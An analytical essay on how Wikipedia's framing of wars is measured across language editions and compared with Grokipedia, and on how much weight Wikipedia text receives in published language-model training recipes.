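The researchers then gave each article a political score by averaging the scores of the news outlets it cited, and subtracted Wikipedia's score from Grokipedia's. Suppose the scale runs from −1 for left to +1 for right. If Wikipedia's article cites outlets that score −0.6, −0.3 and 0, its average is −0.3. If Grokipedia's version cites outlets that score −0.6, 0 and +0.3, its average is −0.1. The difference is +0.2, so Grokipedia's sources are further right than Wikipedia's, though they still lean left on average.

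In Grokipedia's heavily rewritten articles, news sources were further right on average than Wikipedia's but still mostly left-leaning. In the 2025 preprint, Yasseri and Mohammadi put the averages at 25 percent left-leaning for Grokipedia and 31 percent for Wikipedia. The shift was strongest in religion, history, and literature and art, though many articles moved left. Articles very similar to Wikipedia's showed little change. In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), Mohammadi concluded that "AI generation does not remove bias" but changes how and where it enters.

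These scores rate whole outlets based on their audiences on social media, so a football report from a newspaper with left-wing readers counts as left-leaning. They leave out books, journals and government documents. The study is good evidence that Grokipedia uses a different mix of news sources, but only indirect evidence about its framing.

Wikipedia's own grades show a larger difference. Triedman, who works part-time for the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm, and Mantzarlis compared nearly all of Grokipedia with the matching Wikipedia articles. Generally unreliable sources made up 5.4 percent of Grokipedia's citations, nearly twice Wikipedia's share, and generally reliable sources made up only 7.7 percent. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Judging a rival by Wikipedia's grades is a little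 unfair, but the researchers found a similar gap with scores based on outside experts' ratings. Those scores support the broad distinction between serious news outlets and InfoWars, but they don't show whether editors graded the ADL correctly.

Other studies have examined the text itself. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of 1,394 pairs of articles, summarises earlier research that found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly further right. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians, using a program to estimate whether each sentence seemed to be written by a supporter of conservatives or of liberals. Among the 1,022 with voting records in Congress, the text's apparent lean shifted right as politicians became more conservative, about twice as steeply on Grokipedia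 as on Wikipedia. Compared with Wikipedia's, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further left for the most liberal politicians and further right for the most conservative, so it exaggerated the differences between politicians rather than simply favouring one party.

Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the program can't reliably distinguish supporting a position from describing it. In a clearer example of theirs, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law banning abortion after a heartbeat is detectable, but Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The phrase links the signing to his convictions and uses the anti-abortion movement's own name for itself. Grok could have written it from the same newspaper reports that Wikipedia's editors used.

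xAI changed both the sources and the writer, so comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia can't show how much of a frame comes from the choice of sources. The comparison does show that abandoning Wikipedia's rulings on sources is not enough to produce an unframed encyclopedia. If a developer replaced Wikipedia with Grokipedia in a model's training data, the model would get somewhat different frames on some subjects, but about a third of the most edited articles would still be close to Wikipedia's original text.

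## Measured differences between language editions

A contested title or a ruling on a newspaper shows how a frame gets into an article, but not how often Wikipedia's war articles favour a side. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing language editions, since the editors of the Hebrew and Arabic articles on a war often come from opposite sides of it. The claim that Wikipedia's text carries a frame looks weak if both editions treat the combatants alike. It holds if each edition favours its own side, although there are then several frames instead of one.

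### Blame and morality

Oeberst and colleagues (2020) compared Wikipedia articles about 35 conflicts in the languages of the groups involved, such as the Spanish and English articles on the Falklands War. According to the summary in *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026), each edition presented its own group as less immoral and less responsible for the conflict than the opposing group. This is direct evidence of framing, because Entman's definition of a frame includes naming a cause and judging the people involved.

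In the first of three studies, trained raters coded translated articles. In the second, a much larger group of participants judged only the opening sections of articles on many more conflicts, and their judgments showed the same pattern. The third study ruled out the translations and the raters' nationality as explanations.

The bias varied considerably between conflicts. It was stronger for recent conflicts and when more of an article's top editors belonged to the group in question. A later study, *How article category in Wikipedia determines the heterogeneity of its editors*, concluded that the risk of bias is greatest for articles about a country that supplies a large share of an edition's editors. Because the wars in Gaza and Ukraine are recent, the average for all 35 conflicts may understate the bias in articles about them.

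Disagreement between two editions doesn't show which of them is slanted. If Norland started a war with Sudmark, an article in Sudmark's language that blames Norland is correct, and only the one in Norland's language needs fixing. A study that averages over both would still record each edition as favouring its own side.

### Scoring verbs

Xia and Gomez-Zara covered far more text by having software score the verbs. They began with 788 wars since 1900 and dropped those where the opponents shared an official language or where they couldn't establish the opponents' languages, which left 158. They collected 16,058 articles on 2,542 battles in these wars from 20 language editions, leaving out tables, footnotes and infoboxes. Software then translated the non-English articles into English. It also translated the English articles into Spanish and back, so that they would contain the same kind of machine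 wording as the others.

A program next found the subject, verb and object of each sentence and looked up the verb in a list of more than 1,700 verbs. The list scores the subject and the object +1, 0 or −1 on three scales: power (dominance over the other party), agency (acting with intention and control) and sentiment (how favourably the verb presents someone). In "Jack trapped Alice", Jack scores higher than Alice on power and agency.

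Here is how the power scale would work on an invented article with two sentences:

| Sentence | Norland | Sudmark |
|---|---|---|
| "Norland's army overran Sudmark's garrison." | +1 | −1 |
| "Sudmark's garrison met Norland's army at the bridge." | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +0.5 | −0.5 |

In Norland's edition, the gap between the article's own side and the enemy is 0.5 − (−0.5), or +1.0. If Sudmark's editors translate the article word for word, the same text gets the opposite score in their edition, −0.5 − 0.5, or −1.0, because their own side is the one that lost.

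Framing can also change the score. If Sudmark's editors change "met" to "held off", and the list scores "held off" as +1 for its subject and −1 for its object, both averages become zero and the gap disappears. Both versions may be true, since a garrison can hold off an army for a week before the army overruns it. A gap therefore reflects both what happened in the battle and how editors chose to describe it.

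### Strong sides and weak sides

Xia and Gomez-Zara calculated the gap for every battle in which an edition's own language community had fought, and tested whether the gaps were consistently in the same direction. The table gives the six editions with the clearest results. Its last column shows how far each edition's power gap differs from that of English Wikipedia, based on a separate calculation that adjusts for whether the side won or lost and for how people had edited the article.

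| Edition | Own side compared with the enemy | Power gap relative to English |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | More power and agency | +0.34 |
| Hebrew | More power and agency | +0.26 |
| Russian | More power and agency, more positive sentiment | +0.18 |
| Ukrainian | Less power and agency | −0.21 |
| Arabic | Less power and agency | −0.26 |
| Vietnamese | Less power and agency | −0.40 |

English Wikipedia also portrayed its own side as having more agency than the enemy, but not more power. The Russian edition was the only one with a significant difference on all three scales, partly because its articles often mention medals. For example, the Russian article on the Battle of Robat Karim says that an officer died in a bayonet charge and posthumously received the Cross of St George. Including the award is a choice of emphasis, even if the report is accurate.

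A low power score in the table can go with a very favourable frame, because many readers sympathise with a small force that defends itself against a large one. The table therefore does not show that Russian editors flatter their side and Ukrainian editors run theirs down. In Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese articles, the typical words were "resist", "defend" and "protect" when the articles' own side scored high, and words such as "fail" and "unable" when it scored low. Xia and Gomez-Zara suggest that the underlying story may be "we resisted, but ultimately failed".

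Low agency can also reduce blame. An army that others attack, surround and bombard is not making the decisions, so readers are less likely to hold it responsible for the war. The Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese results are therefore compatible with the earlier finding that editions present their own group as less responsible. The Ukrainian edition differed from the English one mainly in presenting the enemy as stronger, rather than Ukraine as weaker. An article about an invasion by a much larger neighbour could produce that result without being slanted.

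A high power score isn't necessarily praise, since "Norland's army crushed the protesters" would give Norland one. German articles gave their own side more power than English articles did, but they also described the enemy more favourably. The power and agency scores can show that two editions describe combatants differently, but someone has to read the text to find out whom the difference favours.

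### Winning, allies and bystanders

An edition's power gap closely follows how often its side won. Across the 20 languages, the rank correlation between the two was 0.95, where 1 would mean that both put the languages in the same order. Japanese has a win rate of 61 percent and the largest gap, while Arabic and Vietnamese have win rates of 31 and 32 percent and much smaller gaps. The same pattern would appear if every edition carried the same text, as the example of the overrun garrison shows.

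The calculation that adjusts for winning and losing is the best answer to this problem, because the six editions still differed from English after it. But the adjustment is rough. It counts each battle as a win, a loss or a draw according to the result in its English Wikipedia infobox, a field that editors fight over and sometimes delete. It doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a rout, or a battle between equals from one in which only one side had aircraft. A more direct test would compare one army's score for the same battle in the two opponents' language editions, since the underlying facts would be the same.

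The results for allies give some support to the idea that winning doesn't fully explain how editions portray their own side. Allies usually win or lose together, so if the outcome were the full explanation, editions that portray their own side as strong should also portray its allies as stronger than the enemy. Xia and Gomez-Zara found no significant difference between allies and enemies in any language tested. This is weak evidence, however, because fewer battles had allies to compare, and Hebrew and Ukrainian had too few to test.

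Editions whose communities had not fought in a war described it similarly. Xia and Gomez-Zara drew a network for each article, linking people, places and armies that appeared in the same statement, and added the verb scores. Similarity between pairs of uninvolved languages ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, and the languages formed no clear blocs. Xia and Gomez-Zara concluded that direct involvement is an important source of the differences, and suggested that editors consult uninvolved editions when they revise articles on their own wars.

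The figures support this sensible advice less than they seem to. The comparison left out every battle in which either language's community took part, so there is no equivalent score for articles in opponents' languages. If the Russian and Ukrainian articles on a battle also scored 0.8, involvement would make little difference by this measure. Uninvolved editions may also agree because their articles are short, or because editors translated them from English. Xia and Gomez-Zara acknowledge that articles with few edits have less room to diverge.

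### Translation and the size of the effect

No list of scored verbs covered all 20 languages, so the results depend on machine translation into English. A translation program can turn "martyred" into "killed" or the reverse, which is a large difference in an article about Gaza. Xia and Gomez-Zara repeated the main test with a second translation service and got consistent results, which makes an error peculiar to one program unlikely but doesn't rule out errors that both programs make.

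Native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and English also judged 50 extracted statements per language. Their judgements of power matched the verb list 68 to 78 percent of the time, with the lowest match in English, which needed no translation. For sentiment towards the subject, the English match was only 29 percent. The power and agency results are therefore usable as averages, but the sentiment results, including the Russian one, deserve little weight. The check included no speakers of Russian, Hebrew, Ukrainian or Vietnamese, although those languages supply four of the six main findings.

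Even the solid differences between language editions are small compared with the variation between articles in the same edition. The outcome of the battle, the editing history and the language together explained between 12 and 16 percent of the variation in the scores. Once outcome and editing were taken into account, language explained about 5 percent of the remaining variation in the power gap. A reader who knows only that an article is in Russian can infer a little about its likely frame, but a critic has to examine the article itself to show that it is slanted.

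### Two decades of old battles

The editions may also become more alike. *Converging "Truths"?*, an unfinished working paper, tracks how articles on about 100 battles changed over two decades. It concentrates on 14 languages and mostly on battles before the First World War. One is Aspern-Essling, where Napoleon fought the Austrians in 1809. Until 2007, the French article recorded a French victory and the German article an Austrian one. The French article then changed to an Austrian victory, but described the result as having no strategic importance. The two articles' figures for French casualties once differed by 9,000 and now differ by 500.

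The study measured such disagreements by comparing the gap between the two sides' numbers in each edition. French accounts of the Battle of Trafalgar put 26,000 men on the French side and 18,500 on the English, a gap of 7,500. English accounts give 30,000 and 17,000, a gap of 13,000. The disagreement is 13,000 − 7,500, or 5,500 men. Two editions that give the same numbers score zero, even if one side far outnumbered the other.

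Disagreement over casualties fell after editors linked an article to its counterpart in another language. Among pairs of articles that already had figures, it dropped from more than 15,000 to about 5,000 within three months and disappeared after a little over a year. Disagreement over troop numbers, however, rose when the links appeared and began to fall only after five or six quarters. Some of that rise came from new articles entering the sample, but editors may also have become less willing to change their own figures when they saw the other side's.

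The researchers compared the wording by using a language model to turn each version of an article into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured each list's distance from the average of all the language versions from 2020. That distance fell by 10 to 12 percent after editors added links or an infobox. This is weaker evidence than the casualty figures, because a three-line article from 2005 will usually be further from the 2020 average than the full article it grew into, even if its editors never looked at another edition. Measuring the distance between the French and German articles in each year would avoid this problem.

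The findings on casualties are encouraging, but they may not apply to current wars. Aspern-Essling has no living participants to edit its article, and historians have had two centuries to compare the archives. The bias that Oeberst and colleagues found was strongest in recent conflicts. The casualty figures also come from infoboxes, which developers usually strip out before training a model, so correcting them could leave the differences between editions in the training text unchanged.

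Language editions can converge without becoming more accurate. Articles in the winners' languages appeared about two years before those in uninvolved languages, started out longer, and were closer to the average from the beginning. If other editions moved towards them, some of the agreement may come from the spread of the winners' account.

### Who controls an edition

Croatian and Serbian are similar enough that a speaker of one can read the other, so their Wikipedias are useful to compare. Xia and Gomez-Zara report that Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024) found that concentrated administrator power allowed nationalist revisionism to persist in the Croatian edition. The Serbian edition, where more people shared control, did not have comparable distortions.

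The contrast is important because both countries had fought in the wars of the 1990s and both had nationalists willing to edit. If national feeling were enough to distort an edition, the Serbian one should have gone the same way. The study was a qualitative comparison of four editions, including the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian ones, so it can't say how often this happens or exclude every other difference between the communities. But it identifies a plausible mechanism, since a small group of administrators that blocks its critics soon has fewer critics. (Ruwiki, whose editors revise articles to comply with Russian law, is a more extreme case.)

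The verb scores show a weak pattern in the same direction. In articles where a few people made most of the edits, the enemy tended to have less agency and the agency gap was larger. A typical increase in concentration had an effect of only around 0.02 to 0.03. Ordinary concentration of editing therefore seems to matter much less than a takeover of the administrators' powers.

### The World Jewish Congress reports

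The World Jewish Congress, which represents Jewish communities in 100 countries, has accused Wikipedia of bias against Israel in several reports. Shlomit Aharoni Lir, an Israeli academic, wrote the first, on the English edition, in March 2024. It is 19 pages long and followed two months of research, according to JNS's *WJC publishes research revealing the roots of Wikipedia’s anti-Israel bias*. Aharoni Lir complained of delegitimising terms, missing context and one-sided sources. According to The Jerusalem Post, she also complained that articles left out facts that might explain Israel's policies.

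A 2025 follow-up compared old and new versions of seven English articles. The organisation's March 2026 report, *Captured Knowledge*, examined the Arabic edition. The reports differ from the academic studies in their selection of articles, coding of text and points of comparison.

| Study | Choice of articles | Coding | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oeberst and colleagues | 35 conflicts | Raters judged translated text | The opponent's edition |
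| Xia and Gomez-Zara | 2,542 battles from lists, categories and links | Software scored verbs | The enemy in the same article |
| World Jewish Congress, English | Selected examples | The author's reading, with interviews of Israeli editors | Earlier versions, in the 2025 follow-up |
| World Jewish Congress, Arabic | Nine selected articles | Close reading and counts of sources | The English edition |

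Selected examples can prove that a fault exists but not that it is common. For the 2025 follow-up, the World Jewish Congress acknowledged choosing articles that reflected a range of distortions. The dates of the older versions also varied widely, from September 2008 for "Jerusalem" to September 2024 for "Mujahideen Brigades". The older "Jerusalem" article called the city Israel's capital, while the March 2025 version stated that Israel and Palestine both claim it. The framing certainly changed, but a comparison with an older version can't show whether the article got worse, because that depends on what reliable sources say.

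The coding was also less independent than that of the academic teams, who checked whether their raters' nationality or their software was producing the results. For the article "Zionism", the World Jewish Congress published a line-by-line critique by a historian who argues that no Palestinian people existed before the 1960s. The historian is therefore taking a side in the dispute, and the critique is not a neutral measurement of it.

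The Arabic report is considerably stronger, because many of its findings need no coding. On 13 December 2025, Arabic Wikipedia's article on the October 7 attacks was titled "Operation Al-Aqsa Flood", Hamas's own name for them. Another article called the Hamas commander Muhammad Deif a "martyr" in the encyclopedia's own voice. The title and the word "martyr" are framing, but the article on sexual violence during the attacks contained a factual error, the claim that a released hostage had retracted her account of an assault. That article had about 500 words, compared with more than 8,000 in English.

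The World Jewish Congress found 68,166 links across Arabic Wikipedia to 32 outlets it considers hostile state media or terrorist propaganda, but about two-thirds lead to Qatari state media, mainly Al Jazeera, which editors of the English edition grade as generally reliable. Around 4,900, or 7 percent, lead to outlets run by or tied to militant groups. That is still a large number, and more than in all other editions combined, though an Arabic encyclopedia would be likely to cite Arabic-language outlets more often than other editions do. Four of the nine chosen articles are about Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and their armed wings, where citations to the groups' own websites are most likely. In the article on Islamic Jihad's armed wing, 19 of the 39 references came from its site.

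English is also an awkward choice for comparison, because the same organisation considers that edition biased against Israel. The comparison also leaves out Hebrew Wikipedia, whose editors replaced "occupation" with "rule" in a title. A better design would give raters translations of the nine articles from Arabic, Hebrew and several uninvolved editions, such as Japanese and Finnish, without telling them which edition each came from. If the Arabic versions differed greatly from the uninvolved ones and the Hebrew versions did not, that would be much stronger evidence that Arabic Wikipedia is unusually slanted.

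### Wikipedia's replies

The Wikimedia Foundation said that the 2024 report lacked adequate references and misunderstood the neutrality policy. In the Signpost article *19-page PDF accuses Wikipedia of bias against Israel*, volunteers JPxG, sawyer-mcdonell and HaeB (2024) pointed out that the report asked for a transparent editing history, which Wikipedia has had for more than twenty years. They also objected to its proposal that editors reveal their real names, because administrators block people who make death threats.

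These replies weaken the report's account of how Wikipedia works, but they barely address its examples of slanted text. JPxG and colleagues conceded that an article can be "grotesquely biased" and stay that way for a while. They said people who object should edit the article and argue their case. That is reasonable advice for most subjects, but less so for one where newcomers must make 500 edits elsewhere before they can change an article. Aharoni Lir later wrote, in Ynet's *The crime of the century?*, that English Wikipedia's editors had dismissed her attempts to engage with them and that approaches to Wikimedia had been unsuccessful.

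The Foundation responded that the Arabic report ignored editorial context, gave no details of its method and confused one editor's views with the whole community's standards, as Stub reported in *Arabic-language Wikipedia filled with terrorist propaganda, bias*. The complaint about method is overstated, because the World Jewish Congress listed the nine articles, the date of the copies and the features it looked for. However, it judged framing by close reading and gave no scores that another team could try to reproduce.

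The complaint about one editor has more substance. Much of the evidence that the edition rejects neutrality comes from a single administrator, its most prolific contributor, who called neutrality a "Western concept" in an opinion piece. The finding that 16 of the 23 administrators had edited at least one of the nine articles proves little, since an administrator may have just removed vandalism or fixed a date. But the edition coloured its logo with the Palestinian flag and staged a blackout in solidarity with the Palestinians. These public acts by the edition itself are hard to reconcile with the idea that the problem is one man's opinions.

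## How much Wikipedia weighs in training data

A slanted article can affect a model only if it makes up enough of the training text, and the inheritance argument depends on Wikipedia's articles having more weight in training than their length alone would give them. Developers can raise that weight by training a model on the encyclopedia several times, or lower it by leaving out a third of the articles. A few developers publish exactly what they did.

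### Weights, passes and the GPT-3 ratio

A source's sampling weight is its share of the training text. Its number of passes is how many times, on average, the model trains on each part of the source, so half a pass means that half the text goes unused. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) calculates the number of passes by multiplying the sampling weight by the total number of training tokens and dividing by the number of tokens in the source.

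Dividing a source's sampling weight by its share of all the text the developers collected tests whether the source counts for more than its length would suggest. A ratio of 1 means the developers used the source in proportion to its size. A ratio of 5 means each of its words counts five times as much as it would at a ratio of 1.

OpenAI published the figures needed to calculate Wikipedia's weight in the training data of GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The shares of collected text and the ratios below are calculated from those figures.

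| Source | Tokens collected | Share of collected text | Sampling weight | Ratio | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 5.0 | 3.4 |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, drawn from datasets totaling about 499 billion. English Wikipedia supplied 3 billion of the 499 billion, or 0.6 percent, but had a weight of 3 percent in training, five times its share of the data. That weight comes to 9 billion tokens, or three passes through the encyclopedia. The published figure is 3.4 passes. Rounding can explain the difference, because a weight of 3.4 percent would also appear in OpenAI's table as 3 percent.

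GPT-3 trained on a typical Wikipedia article nearly eight times as often as on a typical page from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI treated WebText2, a collection of pages that people had linked to on Reddit, similarly. It repeated these sources because it considered them better written, and in return accepted "a small amount of overfitting", where the model might learn the repeated text too closely. The critics are right, at least about GPT-3, that Wikipedia had more weight in training than its length alone would have given it.

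### Published recipes since GPT-3

Two well-known sets of training data from the following years also favoured Wikipedia. One was The Pile, a public collection that *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) describes as 825 gigabytes of text from 22 datasets. The other was used to train LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023, and included Wikipedia in 20 languages.

More recent training recipes differ sharply. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the full training data of a model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, did much the same for a Japanese model trained on four languages.

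| Training data | Year | Wikipedia's share of collected text | Sampling weight | Ratio | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0.6% | 3% | 5 | 3.4 |
| The Pile | 2020 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2 | 3 |
| LLaMA | 2023 | 1.7% | 4.5% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Olmo 3 (pretraining) | 2025 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| LLM-jp-4 (pretraining) | 2026 | 0.06% | 0.4% | 7 | 3.7 |

Olmo 3's pretraining gave Wikipedia almost no extra weight beyond its length. Together with Wikibooks, a sister site for textbooks, it supplied 2.51 billion of 5.93 trillion tokens. Only 4.24 million of the two sites' 6.67 million documents contributed any text, so an article on a war had roughly a one in three chance of being left out. Ettinger and colleagues did repeat other sources, using their mathematical web pages about four and a half times and the best 5 percent of some groups of web pages up to seven times.

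The amount of Wikipedia text in the training data hardly changed while the rest of the data grew. *OLMo* (2024), on the institute's first model, lists 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the same amount, including Wikibooks, out of about 3.9 trillion tokens, or just under 0.1 percent. By Olmo 3, the developers had more than 9 trillion tokens to choose from, and Wikipedia's share had fallen by more than half.

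A larger training set doesn't have to mean fewer passes over Wikipedia, though. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues gave each source a multiplier between 0 and 8. Wikipedia got 8 in every language, most of the large web collections got 1 or 4, and the English web pages with the lowest scores for educational value got 0. The multiplied sources total about 21.9 trillion tokens, and the first phase of pretraining used 6.3 trillion of them, or 29 percent. The model therefore went through Wikipedia about 2.3 times (8 × 0.29) in the first phase, and about 1.4 more times in the second. That is slightly more often than GPT-3 did, even though Wikipedia's share of the training text was only about an eighth as large.

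Both teams chose their weights by experiment. Liu and colleagues trained test models on 13 mixtures and compared the models' scores on Japanese tasks. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models and used the results to predict the best mixture. The weights therefore reflect what helps a model pass tests of knowledge and skill. Neither team considered how its models described wars when setting the weights.

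### The last stages of training

Olmo 3's figure of 0.04 percent leaves out Wikipedia-based text added during midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training. Ettinger and colleagues thought that valuable but small sources had little effect among trillions of tokens, and preferred to save them for this stage. They had another language model write questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages. This material made up 3 percent of the 100 billion midtraining tokens, or 3 billion, more than Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied in all of pretraining. Its share of the midtraining tokens was close to 16 times its share of the text available for that stage, which was only about 0.2 percent.

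Other developers also use Wikipedia late in pretraining. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a first phase of pretraining on varied data and two later phases mainly on high-quality datasets, such as Wikipedia. *MiniLingua* (2025), on a small model for European languages, lists Wikipedia among 35 high-quality datasets for the last phase of pretraining.

When a model sees Wikipedia text during training may matter as much as how much of it the model sees. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models memorise text most strongly when they see it near the end of training. If so, a sentence in the last 100 billion tokens has a better chance of affecting a model's answers than the same sentence in the first trillion. However, neither team tested whether a model that memorises a sentence also adopts its framing in new answers.

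### The share of text about one war

Wikipedia's share of the training text about a particular war is a more useful figure than its share of all training text, which critics and defenders both tend to quote. Most training text is about subjects such as cooking, software or football and has no bearing on how a model describes a war.

Suppose Wikipedia's article on a small battle between Norland and Sudmark has 3,000 words, and the only other accounts are 15 web pages of 200 words each. Wikipedia then makes up half of the text about the battle that a model could learn from, even before any extra weighting. For the whole war, there might be 60,000 words on Wikipedia and 400,000 news reports of 500 words each. Wikipedia's share would then be 0.03 percent, and five times the usual weight would raise it only to about 0.15 percent.

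The wars disputed most fiercely on Wikipedia, such as those in Gaza and Ukraine, also get the most news coverage, so Wikipedia probably has the least direct weight in training data on the wars where critics worry about it most. This complicates the inheritance argument. Wikipedia has much more weight on obscure battles, like many of the 2,542 that Xia and Gomez-Zara scored for power and agency. A reader who asks a chatbot about one of those is more likely to get Wikipedia's version and less likely to know that anyone disputes it.

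A small share may also have less effect than its size suggests. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* reports on models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on a small amount of fact-filled text mixed into ordinary web pages. When that text made up less than a certain share of the mix, the models retained almost none of its facts, and above that share they quickly learned many more. But models may not learn a framing that recurs in hundreds of articles the way they learn a single fact, and today's leading models are far larger than the ones tested.

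### Smaller languages

Wikipedia's weight can also vary between languages within one model. The figures for LLM-jp-4's first phase, calculated from its multipliers, show how much.

| Language | Wikipedia's share of text collected in that language | Wikipedia's share of training text in that language |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| English | 0.05% | 0.43% |
| Chinese | 0.12% | 1.0% |
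| Korean | 0.8% | 6.3% |

Korean Wikipedia is much smaller than English Wikipedia, yet it supplied about one in every 16 Korean tokens. The developers prioritized Japanese, so they had collected only 48 billion tokens of Korean web pages and didn't repeat them. For Japanese, they had gathered patents, parliamentary minutes, government documents and several copies of the web, so Wikipedia's share was small even though it had the same multiplier as in Korean. In Chinese, state media may supply far more text than Wikipedia does.

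Wikipedia can make up a large share of a model's training text in one language and still be a tiny share of the total. Those Korean articles were about 0.015 percent of all the text in LLM-jp-4's first phase, and a model can apply what it learns in one language to questions in another. A question in Korean about a war could therefore get an answer based mostly on English news. A model is probably most likely to inherit Wikipedia's framing in a language with little other text online and an edition that a few administrators control, as in the Croatian case, but the published recipes aren't enough to confirm that.

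### Filters, copies and rewritten articles

The weights in a recipe count only the text that developers label as Wikipedia, but the encyclopedia also affects training data less directly.

Developers use quality filters, programs that score web pages, to decide which pages to keep. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web pages by their similarity to reference collections that included Wikipedia. For LLaMA, Meta trained a filter to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites, and discarded the rest. Both filters select mainly for style and add no text of their own, so two equally polished reports would get nearly the same score whether they used "invaded" or "responded".

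Style and framing can be correlated, however. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 news agency reports about Norland's attack, 600 of which say "invaded", and 1,000 blog posts, 300 of which do. The filter keeps 80 percent of the reports and 20 percent of the posts, regardless of the verb. Filtering then raises the share of pages that say "invaded" from 45 percent (900 of 2,000) to 54 percent (540 of 1,000). A filter trained on pages Wikipedia cites could have a stronger effect, because editors' rulings on sources help determine which pages those are.

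This influence has probably weakened, because some filters now judge pages without using Wikipedia as the example of good writing. Ettinger and colleagues trained their filter mainly on examples of good explanations and chatbot conversations. Liu and colleagues had a language model grade 450,000 web pages for educational value and trained their filter on the grades.

Copies of Wikipedia's text on other websites are a more direct route, because they contain Wikipedia's framing. Common Crawl includes both Wikipedia's own pages and sites that reprint them. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) cites research suggesting that web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources from institutions. Wikipedia fits most of that description.

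Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, limits this effect. Ettinger and colleagues started with 38.7 billion web pages and removed exact copies, which left 12.8 billion. They then removed near-copies, keeping the most recently collected page of each group, which left about 9.7 billion. After these steps, a website that reprints a whole Wikipedia article would usually add nothing. They also removed repeated passages from the remaining pages, but only passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words. The first sentence of a war article is one of the parts editors fight over most, and it is usually shorter than that, so if a hundred otherwise different pages quote it, all hundred quotations could remain.

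Deduplication by matching text also misses translations. If editors translate "Norland invaded Sudmark" into Korean, the framing stays the same, but a program that compares characters finds no match. Some developers create translations themselves. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes training data that includes foreign web pages machine-translated into English and pages rephrased by a language model.

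Text rewritten from encyclopedia articles can carry a frame just as well. The question "Why did Norland invade Sudmark?" presupposes that there was an invasion, whatever the answer says. A model that writes several questions about each passage could repeat that assumption in different words, which deduplication wouldn't catch. It could also soften the wording or drop the attribution. Researchers could compare the original passages with Olmo 3's questions to see which happens more often, since the institute has released both.

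Wikipedia's true weight in training data is higher than the 0.04 percent listed in the recipe, because its text also appears in copies, translations and rewritten versions. This is the strongest reply to those who say that 0.04 percent is too little to matter. How much higher the true weight is remains unknown, because nobody has published a total that includes all three.

### What a snapshot date does

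A snapshot of Wikipedia keeps only one version of a disputed article. If "invaded" is in an article for 18 hours of a typical day and "responded" for six, a snapshot from that week has a one in four chance of containing "responded". If it does, that copy lacks "invaded", and a model that makes three passes over it trains on "responded" three times, even though that wording was in the article for less time. Researchers have shown that snapshots can capture text that editors revert soon afterwards. The risk is greatest in the first days of a war, as with the articles on the invasion of Ukraine.

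Old snapshots also stay in use for years. Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but its separate Wikipedia dataset dates from March 2023, seven months before the October 7 attack. The disputes over "Gaza genocide" and "Nuseirat rescue and massacre" therefore cannot have reached the model through that dataset, though they could have through web pages, which the developers collected up to the end of 2024. In November 2026, *SwaFlow* (2026) described new models trained on the same mixture, including the same copy of Wikipedia.

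A researcher who compares a model's answer with today's Wikipedia article may be using text that the model never trained on. Correcting an article also has no effect on models whose developers keep using an earlier copy.

Training on more than one Wikipedia snapshot gives more weight to text that stays the same between them. LLM-jp-4's recipe includes two English Wikipedia datasets, one of them the older copy with Wikibooks, and each has a multiplier of 8. The model trains on a sentence that appears in both about seven times in total. If editors changed the sentence between the two dates, the model trains on each version only three or four times and learns from both framings.

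### What developers disclose

Leading closed-model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have not published their training recipes, so outsiders don't know how much Wikipedia they used, how many passes they made over it or which snapshots they took.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its form "a common minimal baseline". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for completed forms in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the few they found, for the Polish model Bielik, mentioned the Wikipedias in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland.

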